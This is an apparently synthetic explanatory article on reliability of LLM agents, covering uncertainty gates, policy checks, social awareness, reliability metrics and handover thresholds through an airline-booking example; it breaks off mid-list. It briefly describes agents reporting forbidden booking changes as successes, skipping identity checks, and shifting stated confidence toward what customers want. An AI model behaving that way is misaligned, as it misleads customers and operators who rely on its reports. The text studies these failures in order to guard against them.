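# Uncertainty gates, policy checks and social awareness in LLM agents

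## What brittle failure is, and three ways to guard against it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. An LLM agent runs such a model in a loop, taking in information, choosing an action and receiving the result until the task ends. Companies use agents to write code, search the web and answer customers. Because agents take actions, their mistakes can go beyond a chatbot's wrong sentence to a cancelled booking or a deleted file.

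Some of these errors occur because the agent can't do the task. Others are brittle failures, in which the agent fails at a task it can do because of chance, a small change in conditions, or an unstated assumption. For example, an agent might handle nine refunds correctly and get the tenth wrong, though the tenth customer asked for the same thing. Designers have tried several remedies, including three that focus on individual actions and the people they affect: gates that hold back an action when the agent is unsure, checks of each action against stated rules, and components that take account of the other people involved.

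### The agent loop

Suppose a customer asks an airline's service agent to move a Friday flight to Saturday morning. The program around the model, called the scaffold, gives the model the customer's message, the airline's rules and a list of tools. The model responds with a tool call (a structured request to a piece of software) to look up the booking. The scaffold runs the call and adds the booking record to the conversation, and the model then produces a second call to search for Saturday flights. Neither call changes anything, but the third would replace the Friday flight in the database with the 9.40 on Saturday and charge the customer $85. A write action is a tool call that, like this third one, changes something in the world. A run is one complete attempt at the task, from the customer's first message to the agent's last step.

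That third call is only text, and the booking doesn't change until the scaffold passes it to the database. Before then, the scaffold can check the call and either execute it, return it to the model with an objection, ask the customer a question or pass the case to a member of staff. Once the database has changed the booking, undoing the change may be slow or impossible, since another passenger can take the released seat within seconds.

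The database gives little protection of its own. Suppose the customer's fare forbids changes, and nobody built that rule into the booking software. The software accepts the change, returns a success message, and the agent tells the customer that all is well. The result is a silent wrong state: a harmful or forbidden change that raises no error and that the agent reports as success. (Researchers have counted such violations on simulated airline tasks, a matter for the section on fixed rules.)

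### Capability and reliability

The best-known measure of what agents can do comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs agents on the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The agent's time horizon is the human task time at which the curve crosses 50%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

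A time horizon measures capability, but it does not show which half of the tasks an agent fails or whether it would fail the same half again. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* partly answers this for GPT-5, an older model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Only the failures in that last group are brittle. An operator could keep the agent away from tasks it always fails, once those tasks are identified, but sorting tasks in advance does not help with the ones it fails only sometimes.

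Averages also hide differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In a breakdown by type of task, they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

METR also publishes a stricter horizon, at 80% success, and expects horizons at higher levels of reliability to follow a similar trend. But in a note on the method's limits, one of its main designers explained that the 50% and 80% figures come from one curve with two parameters, so the second is not an independent measurement (METR, 2026). Measuring a horizon at 99% would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than one in a hundred of them faulty, and no such collection exists.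 The designer also warned that some work is worth automating only at 98% success or more, because reliability is critical or the result is hard to verify. Changing a stranger's flight is arguably work of that kind.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) tried to measure reliability directly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They took four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields that certify dangerous machinery, and defined twelve metrics to cover them.

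Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when nothing has changed. Its central metric, outcome consistency, starts from p, the share of runs on a task that succeed. Pass-or-fail results have a variance of p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. Dividing the variance by that peak and subtracting the result from 1 gives the task's score, (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. An agent that succeeds on 9 in 10 runs of each task scores 0.64, and one that succeeds on 5 in 10 scores 0. An agent that fails every time scores 1, because the metric measures only how alike the outcomes are, while accuracy measures success separately.

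An agent is robust if its performance holds up when conditions change in ways that should not matter. Prompt robustness, for example, is accuracy on reworded instructions divided by accuracy on the original wording, capped at 1. If the airline agent handles 80% of requests as first written and 68% of the same requests in sloppier English, its prompt robustness is 0.85.

Predictability is whether a user can infer anything about an agent's success from its stated confidence. It includes calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and actual success. When a calibrated agent gives 80% confidence to each of a set of bookings, 80% of them turn out right. The calibration metric sorts tasks into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual success in each bin, and subtracts the weighted average gap from 1. Rabanser and colleagues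 measure discrimination by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a random success gets a higher confidence score than a random failure. Eight successes and two failures make sixteen success-failure pairs, and if the success has the higher score in twelve of them, AUROC is 0.75. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

An agent can be well calibrated but unable to separate its successes from its failures, and the reverse is also possible. If an agent gets 90 of 100 bookings right and reports 90% confidence on every one, its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is no better than guessing, and nobody could use its reports to find the ten bad bookings. Another agent might report 99% on everything it gets right and 95% on everything it gets wrong. Its confidence is far too high on the failures, but a cut-off at 97% would separate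 them from the successes without error.

Safety, the fourth dimension, is defined narrowly as how often an agent breaks constraints and how bad the damage is when it does. Compliance, the simpler of its two metrics, is the share of tasks without a violation. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller offered a booking reference unprompted. The caller was the account holder, so no harm followed, but a stranger who guessed a reference could have avoided the check the same way. The overall reliability score averages only the other three dimensions, because including safety would hide a rare catastrophe in the average.

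### What the Princeton study found

The study ran agents on two benchmarks, using 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. GAIA consists of questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and the study used the 165 questions in its validation set. τ-bench (tau-bench) simulates customer service with a database, a set of policy rules and a second model playing the customer. A run succeeds only if the database ends in the right state. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

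Each agent attempted each task five times. In further runs, the experimenters reworded the instructions, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of data and tool interfaces. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. A language model, GPT-4o, judged the violations, so the safety scores depend on its accuracy. The experimenters switched off the randomness in how a model picks its words in the models that allowed it. Some variation between runs remained, from sources such as rounding in parallel computation and changes in server load. An operator who leaves the randomness on may therefore see less consistent behaviour than the study did.

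Accuracy rose steeply over the two years, but reliability rose only a little, with moderate reliability gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents coped well with broken tools but poorly with reworded instructions. Across runs, they tended to choose the same kinds of action in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Violations were rarer in the newest models, and wrong charges and refunds were still the most common kind.

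The group publishes its results online in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Accuracy ranges from 16.7% for the weakest agent to 80.0% for the strongest, and overall reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87. The two ranges are hard to compare because an agent that fails nearly every task still scores high on consistency. The agent with 16.7% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.80, and the strongest agent has 0.85. With five runs per task, one run that differs from the other four lowers a task's score to 0.36, so an agent would score 0.85 if about 23% of its tasks had one such run and the rest had none.

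Across the 15 agents, the AUROC for confidence ranges from 0.54 to 0.75, and the most accurate agent is one of two at 0.54, which is close to guessing. Higher accuracy alone can raise the tracker's overall predictability score, which looks much better, ranging from 0.43 for the weakest agent to 0.81 for the strongest. The tracker bases this score on the Brier score, calculated as one minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. An agent that reported 90% confidence after every task would score about 0.32 at 16.7% accuracy and 0.83 at 80%, without being any better at recognizing its own mistakes.

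The current numbers reflect two corrections. An earlier consistency formula overstated the spread and scored every task without a unanimous result as zero, so the range of 30% to 75% in the group's first announcement no longer holds. The group also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from an input file and from copies on the web, and blocked both routes. The tracker includes no models released after May 2026, and several stronger ones have appeared since.

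In *New Paper*, a post on the first version of their study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss how their thesis might fail. They concede that the choice of metrics is partly subjective and that slow progress relative to accuracy may still be fast in absolute terms. They also consider the objection that high enough accuracy would make the issue moot, since an agent that never fails is trivially consistent. They reply that unattended, high-stakes work would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before that held, and they doubt that LLM agents are on course to reach it. That doubt is a forecast, and models have improved quickly since the post, but the objection does not yet apply to agents with 80% accuracy.

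Another measure, pass^k, is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. Rabanser and colleagues credit it to τ-bench. If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass^k equals p^k, so an agent that is right 90% of the time has a 59% chance of getting five out of five and a 35% chance of getting ten out of ten. By contrast, pass@k is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, which suits a programmer who can try five drafts and keep the one that works. Pass^k is more useful to an operator such as an airline, which cannot rebook a passenger five times and keep the best result.

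Two agents with the same 60% accuracy can have very different pass^5 scores. An agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks has a pass^5 of 60%, while one with a 60% chance of success on every task has a pass^5 of about 8%, even though its pass@5 is 99%.

### Three guards

An uncertainty gate is a rule that lets an action through only if an estimate of the agent's confidence is high enough, and otherwise triggers another move. Suppose the customer who wants to leave on Saturday holds two bookings for Friday, one to Lisbon and one back. If the agent changes the first on some runs and the second on others, the gate should detect that the choice is nearly random, hold the write action and have the agent ask which flight the customer means. It could also hand the case to a person or a stronger model, which is called deferral. Asking, refusing and stopping are forms of abstention, which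 means declining to act when acting would be wrong or unjustified. A gate works only as well as its confidence estimates rank correct actions above wrong ones. For the agent that reports 90% on everything, a threshold of 85% lets all ten bad bookings through and a threshold of 95% blocks all ninety good ones. The AUROC figures from Princeton are discouraging, but they describe confidence that agents reported after finishing a task, whereas a gate needs an estimate before the action runs.

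Measuring confidence doesn't help when the agent is sure and wrong. A policy check can help in such cases by testing a proposed action against stated rules before the action runs. In the example of the fare that forbids changes, the agent has found the right booking and the right Saturday flight, and every run leads to the same write action, so an uncertainty gate doesn't stop it. A policy check reads the fare class from the booking record, compares it with the rule and blocks the call, which prevents a silent wrong state. It cannot catch a permitted action that the customer did not want. If the rules allow changes and the agent picks Saturday evening when the customer wanted Saturday morning, the call passes.

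Social awareness is an agent's ability to take account of who the people involved are, what they know and want, and what conduct they would accept. Suppose the Friday booking covers two travellers, and only one of them has written. The request is clear, and the airline lets either passenger change a joint booking, so a confident agent that follows the rules moves both people to Saturday. The second traveller learns of the change at the airport. An agent that kept track of who knew what would have asked whether the other passenger had agreed, or offered to split the booking. This guard has a less fixed place in the loop than the others, because it can either shape which action the agent proposes or supply a reason to hold one back. It also overlaps with policy checks, since an airline can make "ask the other passenger" a written rule once somebody has thought of the case.

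Any of these guards can make a false stop, which blocks a correct action, or a miss, which lets through an action it should have blocked. Because most of a decent agent's actions are correct, even a fairly accurate check produces many false stops. Suppose the airline agent proposes 1,000 booking changes and 40 of them are wrong. A check that catches three-quarters of the wrong changes and blocks only 5% of the right ones stops 30 bad changes, misses 10, and holds up 48 good ones, so more than half of its stops are mistakes. Whether the check is worth using depends on how much harm a wrong change does and how much trouble it is to ask 48 customers a question they have already answered.

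## Measuring how unsure an agent is before it acts

A gate has to estimate uncertainty before the tool call runs, whereas the Princeton study collected its ratings after each task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 120 papers on such estimates and found that researchers had built most of the methods for single questions with single answers. An agent can use the same signals, but each can fail in new ways when actions change the world and each step affects the next.

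### Signals from a single proposal

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The measure of uncertainty that takes the least computation combines the probabilities of the tokens in the proposed call, usually by averaging their negative logarithms. A low average means that the model considered the call likely. A variant uses entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the possible tokens at each position. Both measures take almost no extra computation, but they require access to the token probabilities. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) points out that most frontier models do not consistently provide this access.

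Averaging can also hide the one token that matters. Suppose a call to change a flight has 20 tokens. Nineteen of them, including those for the function name and the date, have a probability of 0.99, and the one that selects the Lisbon booking rather than the return booking has a probability of 0.5. The average is about 0.96 per token, even though the choice of booking is highly uncertain. Multiplying the probabilities gives a lower score, 0.41, but a product shrinks with every added token, so a long correct call can score worse than a short wrong one. Harmless formatting choices can also change the score.

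The second signal is the model's stated confidence. The scaffold prompts the model to write down the probability that its current action is correct. This works with any model and adds about one line per step. The numbers tend to be high and round, and training on human preferences can make them more overconfident. The model also generates them the same way it generates the rest of its text, which can include plausible explanations unrelated to how it reached an answer. A stated 90% may therefore be accurate on average but a poor guide to whether a particular booking is correct. Models also shift their reports towards what the other party seems to want, so an insistent customer could push the number up.

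Oh and colleagues tested both signals on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. They ran two older models, GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5, once through 114 retail and 114 telecom tasks, scored every turn and averaged the scores over each run. The AUROC for predicting failure ranged from 0.47 to 0.66 for the two token-based measures and from 0.52 to 0.69 for stated confidence. Kimi-K2.5's telecom figures are unreliable because it succeeded on 96.5% of those tasks, which leaves only about four failures. Averaging over a whole run is also an imprecise test of a signal that a gate would use just before a write action. Still, the results give no evidence that either signal would make a good gate without further work.

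### Agreement among repeated proposals

A scaffold can also ask the model for ten proposals from the same point, without executing any, and count how many agree. If six would change the Lisbon booking and four the return booking, the agreement is 60%. This method needs only the model's text, and it would show that the model was close to guessing between the two bookings, which the token average hid. It fails when the model makes the same mistake every time, as with the fare that forbids changes.

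Repeated sampling also requires more computation. Taking ten samples at each step of a 20-step run requires 200 generations instead of 20. If only two steps are write actions and the scaffold samples only there, the run needs 38. Repeating whole runs is harder to justify, because if the first run sends an email or deletes a file, the second starts from a changed environment. Whole runs can also differ because of randomness in the environment, which makes it harder to isolate the model's uncertainty.

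Whole runs are easier to repeat when the agent only reads. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta ran four models ten times each on 200 questions from HotpotQA, a set whose answers require facts from more than one article, for 8,000 runs. Ten runs on the same input produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 distinct sequences of actions, depending on the model. Accuracy was 82–87% on questions where the runs followed at most two sequences and 41–65% where they followed four or more. Measures of consistency detected failures with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.78, which is better than most of the figures from τ²-bench, though the task is different and simpler. The accuracy gap remained after controlling for task difficulty, a concern with all such predictors that is discussed in a later section.

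Mehta also tried answering only when three runs agreed. Accuracy rose to 87–88%, 6 to 14 percentage points above a single run, but the agent answered only 54–62% of the questions. For one model, Llama, the runs first diverged at the second step on about half of the tasks. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a few samples early in a run might capture much of the uncertainty signal with far less compute. In a smaller check on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, the models ranked in the same order by consistency.

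Counting agreement requires a rule for when two proposals are the same. For written answers, researchers use semantic entropy. A second model groups the samples by meaning, putting "Paris" and "It's Paris" together, and researchers then calculate the entropy over the groups. Actions need a different rule, based on their effects. Lin and colleagues note that two different database queries may return the same result, while the same call may give different results once the environment has changed. At the airline, one call might identify the Saturday flight by its number and another by its departure time, and both would produce the same booking. Two calls that differ by one character in the booking reference would change different people's trips. Even two identical calls can differ in effect, since running "charge $85" a second time takes another $85.

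τ-bench avoids the problem by comparing the final state of the database, and an operator with a test copy could run each proposal on the copy and do the same. That would not settle every case. Oh and colleagues point out that a step often has several valid actions, so disagreement may reflect a free choice and not a lack of knowledge. An agent that looks up the booking first on some runs and the Saturday flights first on others is inconsistent but not in trouble.

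### Internal activations and the run so far

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations, the numbers passing between its layers, and predicts whether the output is right. It adds almost no computation to a step, so a scaffold could run one before every call. Using a probe requires access to the model's internals, which most customers of closed models don't have. The studies that Lin and colleagues review suggest that activations carry information about errors and unanswerable questions that does not appear in the model's written output, but most of that evidence comes from factual questions. Lin and colleagues found no study of whether a probe trained on such questions also works for actions in long runs with tools. The closest work they cite includes a method that detects a wrong choice of tool before the call runs and a preprint that uses probes to abort runs likely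 to fail.

The last signal comes from the record of the run. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, start from the observation that token probabilities can stay high while an agent repeats itself or misuses a tool. Their method scores each step on up to four things:

- how improbable its content words were, leaving out numbers and common words such as "the";
- how closely it repeats the agent's recent messages;
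- how far a tool's result is in meaning from the call that produced it;
- how far the user's reply is from the agent's last message.

Each step's risk is the largest of these values after weighting. The score for the run combines the average of its riskiest steps with the single worst one, so that twenty smooth turns can't average away one bad episode. The method measures repetition by multiplying similarity of meaning by word overlap. An agent that lists five different flights in similar sentences therefore gets a lower repetition score than one that offers the same flight five times.

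On τ²-bench, the method improved AUROC by up to 37.1% over the measures it was compared with. It is better suited to detecting that a run is in trouble than to judging a single call. For example, if the agent changes the wrong booking and the database returns a normal confirmation, the call and the result match well, so the error has little effect on the score.

A wrong step can even make the next one look safer. If the agent opens the wrong passenger's record with full confidence, it receives a real record with real flights, so its later steps look consistent. Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, describes this effect and plans to reduce it by carrying less confidence forward whenever a tool's result contradicts what the model expected. The proposed method also scores planning, choice of tool and choice of arguments separately at each step, which would show whether the doubt is about changing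 a flight at all or about which flight to change. Where token probabilities are unavailable, the method would use 5 to 10 samples instead and could not separate these scores. Mao has not yet reported results for agents.

### Five sources of uncertainty

All these signals can be reduced to a single number, which does not show where the uncertainty comes from. Lin and colleagues distinguish five sources, each with its own remedies. The airline examples below are illustrations.

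| Source | Example at the airline | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | "My Friday flight", from a customer with two | Ask the customer |
| Missing knowledge | The agent lacks the change fee for this fare | Look it up or hand the case over |
| Unreliable tool | The search returns an old seat count | Repeat the query or check another source |
| Accumulated error | The agent opened the wrong record six steps ago | Go back and replan |
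| Other agents | A pricing agent passes on a guess as a fact | Weigh the claim by its source, or have it settled independently |

A gate that receives only an agreement score can't tell whether the agent should ask the customer or search the fare rules. Suppose 60% of the samples agree in each of two cases. In the first, the samples disagree about which Friday flight the customer means, so the agent needs to ask, because the fare rules don't contain that information. In the second, they disagree about the change fee, so the agent needs to search the fare rules, because customers don't know the airline's fee table.

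The first two sources are known in statistics as aleatoric uncertainty, which lies in the task itself, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned. In theory, one can separate them by comparing many models that all fit the training data. The average uncertainty within each model is the aleatoric part, and the disagreement between models is the epistemic part. An operator normally has only one model, so there is no disagreement to measure, and the calculation attributes all the uncertainty to the task even when the model lacks a fact. One substitute, which Lin and colleagues describe and credit to Hou and colleagues (2024), is to clarify an ambiguous question in several ways and treat disagreement between the answers as a sign of ambiguity. If "the flight to Lisbon" and "the flight back" each produce a stable answer, the uncertainty came from ambiguity in the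 request.

The other three sources lie partly outside the model, so examining the model more closely does not reveal them. Oh and colleagues tested one case of this on τ²-bench, where a second model plays the customer. They had the agent's model estimate how predictable each customer message was, and its estimates differed markedly from the probabilities of the model that wrote the message. A separate model instructed to predict the next message came closer to those probabilities in many cases. When several agents vote, those built on the same model may share the same error. If five agents always vote the same way, their votes give no more information than one.

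### Actions that lower uncertainty and actions that raise it

Most methods score a whole run's uncertainty by adding up or averaging the uncertainty of its steps. Oh and colleagues object that this treats every step alike, even though some steps are meant to remove uncertainty. They sort an airline agent's actions into five kinds, of which only two bring in new information: looking something up and asking the customer a question. The other three are thinking, changing the database and reporting a final result.

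When a customer has not said which Saturday flight would suit, one agent might reason its way to a choice and another might ask. Oh and colleagues argue that the first will often look more confident, although the second is more likely to end with the right booking, so averaging the scores for each step can favour the worse run. Consistent with this, average uncertainty in their measurements followed a similar course in successful and failed runs, and on the telecom tasks it fell more sharply towards the end of the failed runs.

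The proposed score can fall as well as rise. A classifier first decides whether an action seeks information and whether the conversation and the rules support it. If both hold, the score falls by the amount of information the reply gives about the customer's original request. Otherwise, it rises by the uncertainty of the action plus that of the response. A well-founded question about the Saturday flight would lower the score, while a lookup with an invented booking reference would raise it.

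This is a sketch, and Oh and colleagues have not tested whether it predicts failure better than an average does. The amount of information in a reply is hard to estimate, and the classifier may be a language model that makes mistakes. Information also reduces uncertainty only on average. A single lookup can increase it, such as by revealing a second booking on Friday that nobody had mentioned. The agent ought to be less sure after that lookup, but a score that rewards every sound lookup would show it as more sure.

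### From confident steps to a confident run

Even perfectly calibrated confidence scores for each step do not determine the chance that the whole run succeeds. Lin and colleagues show this with a two-step run in which one toss of a fair coin decides both steps. Each step succeeds half the time, and the agent reports 50% confidence at each. If both steps succeed on heads, the run succeeds half the time. If the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the run never succeeds. The agent's reports are perfectly calibrated and identical in both cases, but multiplying them gives 1/4, which is wrong in both.

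The missing piece is the correlation between the steps. Write p₁ and p₂ for their success rates and ρ for the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Then

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

With both rates at one half, this comes to 1/4 + ρ/4, so the product of the confidences is right only when ρ is zero. The correct product uses each step's chance of success given that all the earlier steps succeeded. When both steps need heads, that is 1/2 × 1.

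The example assumes that a run succeeds only if every step does, which is not true of an agent that can retry a failed search. It also counts a step as successful when it meets its local goal. Counting a step as successful only if the run can still be completed afterwards would remove the heads-and-tails case, because a first step that guarantees the second will fail would no longer count as a success. But nobody can observe that kind of success during the run, and estimating it brings back the original problem.

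Overconfidence makes the product too high. If an agent reports 99% confidence at each of 20 independent steps but the true success rate is 95%, the product is 82% and the real chance of success is 36%. Dependence between steps usually makes the product too low, because an early choice, such as which record to open, helps or spoils every later step. Lin and colleagues measured this effect on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks in which a built-in planner can detect whether a step moved the agent further from its goal. With Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the true success rates of the first 20 steps gave 49%, but 62% of runs reached that point without an error. At 50 steps, the figures were 14% and 27%.

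### Stated confidence against a step counter

Long runs fail more often than short ones, so a confidence score may look good only because it tracks length. To check for this, Lin and colleagues had the agent state at every step the probability that the run would succeed, then compared these scores with a baseline that used only the current step number. They tested Qwen2.5-32B and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 300 HotpotQA questions, with at most six steps per question, and Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on ALFWorld, with at most 50 steps per run.

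Stated confidence did not consistently beat the baseline, the step number. With Qwen2.5-32B, its AUROC was 0.59 against 0.56 for the step number, a difference that was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. With Gemini, whose runs were short and similar, stated confidence ranked runs better, and the step number was no better than guessing. On ALFWorld, the step number did better, scoring 0.76 with Qwen3.5-9B and 0.77 with Llama, against 0.53 and 0.29 for stated confidence. Llama's 0.29 means its stated confidence was usually higher in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded.

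The step number did well on ALFWorld because successful runs ended early and failing ones went on towards the limit. It would make a poor gate because it gives every run at step 12 the same score and can't show which of two booking changes at that step is wrong. The comparison still shows a weakness in the stated forecasts, which ranked runs worse than the step number did. Multiplying the agent's confidence in its individual actions worked better, with an AUROC of 0.63 for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.73 for Qwen3.5-9B. But this running product falls at every step unless the agent reports complete certainty, so it is partly a step counter too.

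All four models were too optimistic late in their runs. Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts were 12 percentage points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. Gemini's were 25 points too high early and 61 points too high late, though the second figure comes from only 13 forecasts. An average over the whole run can hide this drift because early and late errors partly cancel.

Adjusting an agent's forecasts afterwards improves only their calibration. Lin and colleagues fitted a correction that maps each forecast to the success rate observed for it, without reversing the order of any two. For Llama, the calibration error fell almost to zero, but the AUROC ended at 0.50 because the corrected forecast was nearly the same every time. On HotpotQA, as few as 25 labelled runs usually improved calibration, but more labels did not improve the ranking of successes above failures,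 which a gate depends on.

These results are limited because all the long runs come from two small open models on one simulated benchmark. The only frontier model in the experiment, Gemini, did the short task. Its forecasts ranked runs better than the step number did, so stronger models may also do better on long tasks, but the experiment did not test this. The forecasts also concerned the whole run, whereas a gate applies to the next action.

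In the ALFWorld runs, the first wrong step came about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way through for Llama. The models' average stated confidence in that step was 86% and 84%, respectively, so a gate set at 80% would have let a typical first error through. The agent later recovered in about six in ten of these runs, but only 10% of Qwen's and 8% of Llama's succeeded, because recovering had used up the steps they needed.

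## Choosing between acting, asking, handing over and stopping

The right threshold for a gate depends on how much a wrong action costs compared with a question.

### Where to set the threshold

Suppose a right action is worth B, a wrong one costs L, and a question to the customer costs q but always leads to the right action. An agent that acts with confidence p can expect pB − (1 − p)L. An agent that asks gets B − q. Acting is the better choice when

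pB − (1 − p)L > B − q, which rearranges to p > 1 − q/(B + L).

B + L is the difference in value between a right action and a wrong one. The agent should ask when the chance of a mistake, multiplied by B + L, exceeds the burden of the question, q. Suppose B = 1 and q = 0.2. If a wrong booking change does as much harm as a right one does good (L = 1), the agent should act without asking only when its probability of being right is above 0.9. If the wrong change does 99 times as much harm (L = 99), the threshold is 0.998.

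Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject an unclear case instead of guessing, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with the cost-based version. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives the threshold as (abstain − wrong)/(right − wrong), where each term is a reward. Substituting B − q for abstain, −L for wrong and B for right gives the formula above. Stopping without asking has a reward of 0, so the threshold for acting rather than stopping is L/(B + L). With B = 1, this is 0.5 when L = 1 and 0.99 when L = 99. Stopping is better than asking only when the burden of the question, q, is greater than the benefit of the action, B, or when there is nobody to ask.

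A threshold of 0.998 is easy to calculate but hard to check. To be 95% sure that fewer than 10% of the actions above a threshold are wrong, an operator needs to check 29 independent actions and find no errors. To be equally sure that fewer than 0.2% are wrong, the operator needs to check about 1,500 and find none, or about 2,400 if one is wrong. This tests only the average error rate of all actions above the threshold, whereas the formula concerns the least confident actions that still pass, which are fewer and more likely to be wrong.

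Making mistakes less harmful is often easier than proving that they are rare. Suppose the airline lets customers reverse a change for a day. If somebody is sure to notice a wrong change, and correcting it means a loss of u, the average loss from acting is only (1 − p)u and the threshold falls to 1 − q/u. At u = 0.4 the agent should act when p is above 0.5, and below u = 0.2 it should never ask. This offers no protection against a silent wrong state, because somebody has to notice the mistake to reverse it.

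A single threshold for every tool call therefore makes little sense. A lookup needs hardly any gate, and a change that the customer can reverse for free needs a moderate one. Cancelling a non-refundable ticket probably needs confirmation every time, since no available confidence score can support a threshold of 0.998. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) also supports varying the threshold, because it finds that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and that separate thresholds for each class can do better. An airline whose agent is overconfident about refunds but not about seats could set a higher threshold for refunds.

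### Looking something up

The mildest alternative to acting is to look something up, which changes nothing and takes only time and computation. *Towards Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2024) introduced UALA, an early gate that decides when a question-answering agent should do this. The agent first answers from memory and keeps that answer if its uncertainty is below a threshold. Otherwise it searches Wikipedia or Google and answers again, and if the new answer is still too uncertain, it asks a person.

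To set the threshold, Han and colleagues ran the model on a few hundred training questions and kept the ones it answered correctly. In the main version, they set the threshold so that 90% of those correct answers have uncertainty below it, which means about one correct answer in ten triggers an unnecessary search. The calculation doesn't use wrong answers, so the method controls the rate of unnecessary searches but not how many wrong answers fail to trigger a search. That depends on how well the uncertainty signal separates wrong answers from correct ones.

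On 500 HotpotQA questions, an old ChatGPT model answered 34.8% correctly from memory. An agent that used the search tool on every question got 32.0%, with 2,114 tool calls. UALA got 38.2% with 403 calls, and a version that measured agreement among repeated samples got 39.8% with 1,183. When a simulated person answered the questions that remained uncertain, the first UALA version rose to 41.4%, but this figure assumes perfect help because the simulated person's answers came from the answer key.

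Searching did not always help. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, Llama 2 70B scored 64.7% from memory and 56.7% with UALA. UALA reached 69.8% when the agent returned to its first answer whenever a search produced no answer. Stated confidence was also an awkward basis for deciding when to call a tool. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 increased the number of tool calls from 97 to 1,109 and lowered accuracy from 37.2% to 34.4%. When a model's stated confidence takes only a few round values, a small change in the threshold can reverse the decision for hundreds of questions.

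### Handing the step to a larger model

A larger model costs less to consult than a person and is always available, but it can be wrong. If it is right with probability r, the same calculation gives a threshold of r − q/(B + L). With r = 0.95, q = 0.2 and L = 99, the threshold is 0.948. The smaller model should handle any step itself if it is more likely to be right than the larger one, however large the loss from a mistake.

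*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) tested such a handover. At each step, a small model reasons about the situation and proposes an action, and the scaffold calculates an uncertainty score from the token probabilities. If the score is below the threshold, the scaffold carries out the action. If not, a large model reasons from scratch, and the scaffold carries out whatever action the large model chooses.

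Piatrashyn and colleagues first checked whether to score the agent's action or the reasoning before it. They ran the small model Qwen3-80B through 100 household tasks in ALFWorld and had GPT-5.2 judge all 2,411 steps. It marked 856 as wrong. Scores calculated from the action's tokens separated right steps from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71, compared with 0.60 to 0.68 for scores calculated from the reasoning.

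The operator budgets for a number of calls to the large model, here five per task on average, and picks the threshold that would have produced that number in the 100 calibration runs. This method doesn't estimate how harmful mistakes would be. The actual number of calls differs somewhat from the budget because the large model's actions lead to situations that the small model never reached during calibration.

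On 400 new ALFWorld tasks, Qwen3-80B alone succeeded 68.3% of the time for $9.22 in total, and GPT-5.2 alone succeeded 78.3% of the time for $45.21. When Qwen3-80B handed over steps based on its uncertainty, the pair succeeded 80.8% of the time for $16.25, with GPT-5.2 choosing about 15% of the actions. Handing over steps at random, at the same intended rate, gave 77.0% for $14.15. So of the 12.5 points gained over Qwen3-80B alone, 8.7 came from having a better model choose some of the steps, and 3.8 came from using uncertainty to select those steps. On MiniGrid, a maze with a key and a locked door, the pair reached 95.0% with the uncertainty score and 93.0% with random handovers, while GPT-5.2 alone reached 99.0%.

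The timing of the handovers may explain part of this. In ALFWorld they came mostly late in the run, after the small model had gone wrong and its uncertainty had risen. A household task can still be completed at that point, but in the airline tasks the larger model would often take over after the small model had changed the booking.

### Asking a person

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built a gate with a statistical guarantee. Their system, KnowNo, serves robots that take instructions in ordinary language. Told to put the bowl in the microwave when the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one, the robot should ask which. A language model lists four possible next steps, the scaffold adds "an option not listed here", and the model assigns each of the five a probability. A method called conformal prediction then decides whether those probabilities justify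 acting:

1. People label 400 example scenarios with the right option.
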